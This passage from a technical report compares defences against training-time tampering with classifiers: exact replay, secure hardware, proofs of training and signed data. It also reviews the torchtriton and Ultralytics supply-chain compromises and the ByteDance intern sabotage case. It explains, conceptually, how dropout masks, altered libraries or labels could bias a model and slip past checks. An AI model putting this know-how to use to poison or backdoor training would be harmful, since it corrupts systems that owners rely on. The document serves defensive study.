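### Repeating a run exactly

An auditor could instead rerun the training with the same data and random choices and compare the final weights. The rounding differences described earlier, which also arise between different types of graphics processor, make this difficult. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a correct rerun may not match the original bit for bit. An auditor who allows for small differences gives a dishonest trainer room to hide changes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that earlier schemes that compared weights this way were vulnerable to forgery.

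The paper's own method removes all the differences. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the finished model needs and rounds the result of each layer. When a value lies close to the point between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. The trainer and auditor both hash their weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they use a binary search to find the first point where they disagree, so a judge has to rerun only a short part of the training.

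Srivastava and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image network on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare's works. The weights matched exactly across three types of GPU. The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal training, and the auditor needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is a bigger problem, because the compressed rounding records took about 91 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2, or about 7 TB and 39 GB for the complete runs. Almost all of this is waste, since the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions in each step. A trainer and auditor with the same type of processor can avoid the records, because repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical results.

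Exact replay would expose a hand-picked dropout mask, because the auditor would generate the mask from the shared seed and get different weights after the first tampered step. Srivastava and colleagues had to write their own dropout function because PyTorch's random numbers were not repeatable for long inputs. They showed that honest runs match but did not test an attack. The auditor also needs a clean copy of the software, since another copy of the altered library would reproduce the attack.

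If an owner suspects neuron separation and the trainer has saved the weights at regular intervals, the auditor can replay one randomly chosen interval instead of rerunning the whole training. The auditor would need to replay more intervals to catch an attack limited to a few steps.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware such as Intel SGX protects a program's memory and can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, which is called attestation. Yuan and colleagues propose placing only the random number generator inside such hardware and having it sign each number, so that the training software could check the signature before using the number. They assume that the rest of the software is intact, but their own attack replaces the dropout layer, and the replacement could accept correctly signed numbers and ignore them.

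Running the whole training program inside secure hardware would stop a cloud operator from replacing the layer after the program has started. This used to be impractical for large models, but the latest graphics processors have reduced the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight processors with the protection on and off. Protected training took about 11% to 13% longer in the usual number format and 24% longer in a more compact one. Nearly all the extra time was spent encrypting traffic between processors. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds.

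Older graphics processors lack this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a secure central processor, which is much slower but more widely available. The secure processor keeps the model, the random numbers and the update rule, while the graphics processors compute the gradients. The secure processor then recomputes a random selection of those gradients. This made training language models 4.4% to 14.9% slower, whereas running everything on the secure processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

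The system is for differentially private training, and Ge and colleagues did not test it against per-class attacks. Its design depends partly on the limit that private training places on the size of each example's gradient, which means a forged result that escapes the checks can do only limited damage. Ordinary training has no such limit. The two kinds of processor round differently, so the checks must accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest operator can hide small changes among them. Ge and colleagues therefore cap the running total of these discrepancies.

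No secure hardware helps if the owner unknowingly supplies altered software. Attestation would correctly report the altered version, but the owner would still have to notice that it differs from the official one. The thread attack described earlier also works from outside the protected program. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor can undermine all the guarantees.

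### Proofs of training

A proof of training would let an owner verify the computation without trusting the hardware or rerunning any of it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training substantially harder than proving a single prediction, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

Proving how a model was trained still takes far too long for most full training runs. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step on VGG-11, an image network. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for the same system with a batch of 16 images. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving 12 epochs of CIFAR-10 training with 16-image batches would take nearly a year.

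Proving how a model was fine-tuned can take much less time if the training changes only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per step, depending on how many weights the training can change. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second.

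Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs on test data instead of proving the training steps. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the data. The parts of the computation they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method could help an auditor who is not allowed to see the model. Ana receives her model's weights, so she can run the same test without a proof.

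Even a complete proof of training could miss a dropout attack. If the trainer may choose the dropout mask as an input to the proof, a hand-picked mask is valid. The proof must also show that the mask came from an agreed seed, as Verifiable Dropout tries to do. Nobody has combined the two approaches for a complete classifier.

### Signed data

An owner can hash or sign the training data before sending it to the provider. Hashing takes little compute, and an ordinary computer can process the CIFAR-10 training images, which total about 150 MB, in about a second. A signature shows whether the stored file has changed, but not whether the provider trained on it.

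A stronger version includes the signed data in a proof of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* does this by tying its proofs to a record of where the data came from, with the proving overhead given above. The survey describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about either, such as how many examples carry a given label.

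None of this protects an owner who signs wrong labels. If Ana's label vendor marks violent images as "benign" before she receives them, her signature will still be valid and every honest provider will reproduce the bias. A signature from the vendor would at least show who supplied the labels. Signing also fails if an attacker changes the labels only in memory.

### Which checks cover which attacks

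No one has published a test of any of these checks against a complete per-class attack. In the table, bold entries come from experiments, and the rest are inferred from how each check works. A full proof of training would cover roughly the same attacks as exact replay if it also fixes the random choices.

| Attack route | Verifiable Dropout | RNGGuard | Replicated training | Exact replay | Secure hardware | Signed data |
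|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider hand-picks dropout masks | **Detected three simpler kinds of tampering** | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Altered dropout layer in the owner's software | Partly | No, if the layer draws honest numbers and ignores them | No | Yes, with a clean copy | No | No |
| Altered starting weights | No | **Yes** | Yes, if the owner supplies them | Yes, with a clean copy | Only against the provider | No |
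| Provider reorders the data | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if the protected program sets and checks the order | No |
| Delayed threads | No | No | Perhaps | No, because asynchronous runs do not repeat exactly | **No, in a partial test** | No |
| Wrong labels from a vendor | No | No | No | No | No | No, but can show who supplied them |
| Labels changed in memory by an altered library | No | No | No | Yes, with a clean copy | No | No |
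| Provider plants a backdoor | No | No | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | No |

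## Incidents and surveys from deployed systems

A per-class attack on a real system requires access to a training run. Both outsiders and insiders have gained such access or come close to it. The best-documented cases are two compromised software packages and a dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. No published account of these cases describes a change in a classifier's precision or recall for a chosen class.

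### A package with a borrowed name

In December 2022, malicious code reached the machines of people who had installed "nightly" builds of PyTorch, which contain its newest and least tested code. At the time, these builds needed a helper package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. In this attack, known as dependency confusion, the installer fetched the uploaded package because it gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own index (PyTorch, 2022).

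Anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It contained a program that recorded the machine name and username and copied the environment variables, which often hold passwords for cloud services. The program also read up to 1,000 files in the user's home directory and everything in the folder for SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. It then uploaded all of this except files of about 100 kilobytes or more.

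PyTorch reported that the program stole data, but did not report any change to training. The stable releases were unaffected. On an affected machine, the program ran only if the user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to Wiz (2022), a security company that keeps a database of incidents, the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

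The program ran with the user's permissions on machines set up for machine learning. A program with that access could have replaced PyTorch's dropout function instead of copying files. The stolen keys and passwords could also have let someone log in to a training server later.

### A hijacked release

Two years later, an attacker compromised Ultralytics' vision software, a package that people use to train image classifiers. It had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four malicious versions and explains how the attacker published them.

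In the first round, the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the project's automated build system reused between builds. That system then built and published the malicious packages. In the second round, the attacker used an upload password that the project no longer needed but had not revoked.

The malicious code in the compromised Ultralytics Python packages installed XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processors to earn cryptocurrency. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the packages were available for more than 12 hours.

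PyPI can store an attestation with each release, which is a signed record of where and how the package was built. The first round went through the project's normal release process, so its attestations pointed to the project's real build system. They helped investigators narrow down the cause, but an owner who checked only that a release came from the official build system would have accepted the malicious version. The second round had no attestations and no matching activity in the project's source code, so investigators could tell that it had bypassed the normal process.

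PyPI advises developers to specify the exact version and checksum of every package they depend on. A developer who had specified an earlier version of the Ultralytics package would not have automatically received any of the four malicious versions.

The Ultralytics case came closer than the torchtriton case to meeting the conditions for a per-class attack, because the malicious code arrived inside the software that trains the classifier. Neuron separation, which depends on dropout, would still have failed for most users because Ultralytics classifiers leave dropout off by default. An attacker in the same position could instead have changed labels in memory.

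### The intern at ByteDance

Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that ByteDance dismissed an intern on its advertising technology team in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project.

ByteDance commented publicly only in October, after a report about the case had spread on the messaging service WeChat. According to TechNode (2024), the company said the interference had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project, and called claims of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives a figure of $10 million, which comes from social media posts that the company disputes.

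*AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises an internal notice that followed on 5 November. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, and had written and altered code to attack the training of research models in June and July.

ByteDance then sued in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

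The total penalty is not entirely clear from the reports. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on a copy of the ruling, that the intern also forfeited all wages. The intern describes the 500,000 yuan as three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages.

### What the two sides say happened

The intern and several former colleagues disagree about the scale of the interference. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, the intern admitted using a program written by GPT to stop or freeze the jobs of one other intern, who had allegedly been taking computing resources from the rest of the team. The intern said this happened about five times over roughly ten days and affected nobody else's experiments.

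Former colleagues answered with a written statement. 凤凰网科技 names three signatories, while 虎嗅网 counts five. The signatories say the interference lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and damaged two projects, the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku. They allege changes to several parts of training, including the optimiser, which updates the weights, and data shuffling. An earlier web page, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, also alleges tampering with PyTorch's source code and with random choices. These technical details remain one side's unverified claims, and press accounts of the ruling do not report which of them the court accepted.

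Neither side describes a per-class attack. The two projects the colleagues named generate images and video, so they have no confusion matrix for calculating precision and recall. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, and these models would not usually have a fixed set of classes either.

The colleagues say that training failed repeatedly from May to July and that they could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault. They say that on 30 July, while investigating another failure, they happened to notice altered PyTorch files on one machine, including part of the code that loads training data. Login records then led them to the intern.

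If this account is right, a team with direct access to its own machines took months to explain obvious failures. A per-class attack would give a team less reason to investigate, because training would finish normally and overall accuracy would be acceptable.

### From access to a biased class

| Case | What the attacker reached | Reported use | Suitability for a per-class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
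| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Machines of people testing new builds | Copying files and passwords | Possible in principle, but the attacker would not know each victim's classes |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | A package that trains image models | Mining cryptocurrency | Better, but again with unknown classes for most victims |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Colleagues' training jobs | Stopping jobs, with wider tampering alleged | Good access and inside knowledge, but the named projects were not classifiers |

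The last column is an inference from the kind of access in each case. It suggests one reason why someone who compromises a popular package would choose theft or mining. Passwords and processor time are useful whoever the victim is, while a biased class is useful only if the attacker knows what the victim's model does and can benefit from its errors. Without labels, the attacker may not even be able to choose which class to bias, as the blind attacks on CIFAR-10 showed.

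An attack on a particular company makes more sense. Yuan and colleagues imagine attackers who want their malware to pass a company's detector. The attackers break into the computer of the employee who manages the company's machine learning packages and replace the dropout code, so that the next detector is more likely to classify files as harmless. They know which class they want to affect and would benefit from every additional error. This kind of break-in is familiar, but the attack on dropout has worked only in the laboratory.

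The real cases that Yuan and colleagues cite for their threat model do not fully support it. One is the torchtriton compromise. Another, cited as an example of a rogue employee, is a news story about a Google engineer who spied on users' chats. It shows that an employee can abuse privileged access, but it involves private data, not model training.

Prabhu and colleagues write that attackers have exploited sources of randomness in real systems, but their examples from machine learning come from research papers. They describe supply-chain attacks on machine learning frameworks as underexplored, so researchers may know little about how often such attacks occur.

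### Why a lack of reports would be weak evidence

The package compromises were discovered quickly. PyTorch learned of the malicious torchtriton package within six days of the first affected installations, and the Ultralytics attack was over in four days. Both programs did things that security specialists know to look for, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or running a known mining program. A per-class attack need not do either once installed, and its main effect is to change the finished model's errors.

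Before such an attack could become a public incident, the owner would have to calculate per-class results, recognise the shift as abnormal, trace it to tampering and then disclose it. Suppose that 30% of attacks pass each of these steps. The chance that any one attack leads to a public report is then:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81%

If 100 attacks took place, each with an independent 0.81% chance of being publicly reported, the chance of no public reports would be (1 − 0.0081)<sup>100</sup>, or about 44%. Having no reports would therefore be weak evidence that no attacks were happening.

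The answer changes greatly if owners are more careful. If half of all attacks pass each step, 6.25% lead to a report, and the chance of hearing about none of the 100 falls to about 0.2%. These percentages are invented, and choosing between them requires knowing how owners test and investigate their models. Disclosure is uncertain too, since ByteDance made its first public statement about two months after it dismissed the intern, and only once the story was circulating.

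The same calculation does not show that attacks are likely. Attackers who want to get past a filter may find it easier to alter the images or files they submit, and those who have broken into a company may prefer to steal its data.

### What owners check

Surveys of practitioners could help supply the missing percentages if they asked about per-class testing. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At 25 of them, interviewees said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would affect their organisation most, interviewees named data poisoning most often. Yuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that outsourced training is increasingly popular.

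The interviews suggest that many organisations were worried about poisoning and poorly prepared for it, but they are six years old and cover a small group. They also concern security practice, which doesn't show whether an organisation checks precision and recall for every class. An organisation without specialised security tools may still calculate both in ordinary testing, and one with such tools may look only at overall accuracy.

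Several of the attack experiments described earlier report only overall accuracy, which is some indirect evidence about testing habits. Companies may be more careful, particularly when one kind of error costs them money or puts people at risk. A bank that screens payments for fraud, for example, has a reason to count missed frauds separately from false alarms. Owners of models with hundreds of classes have more figures to examine and less reason to care about each.
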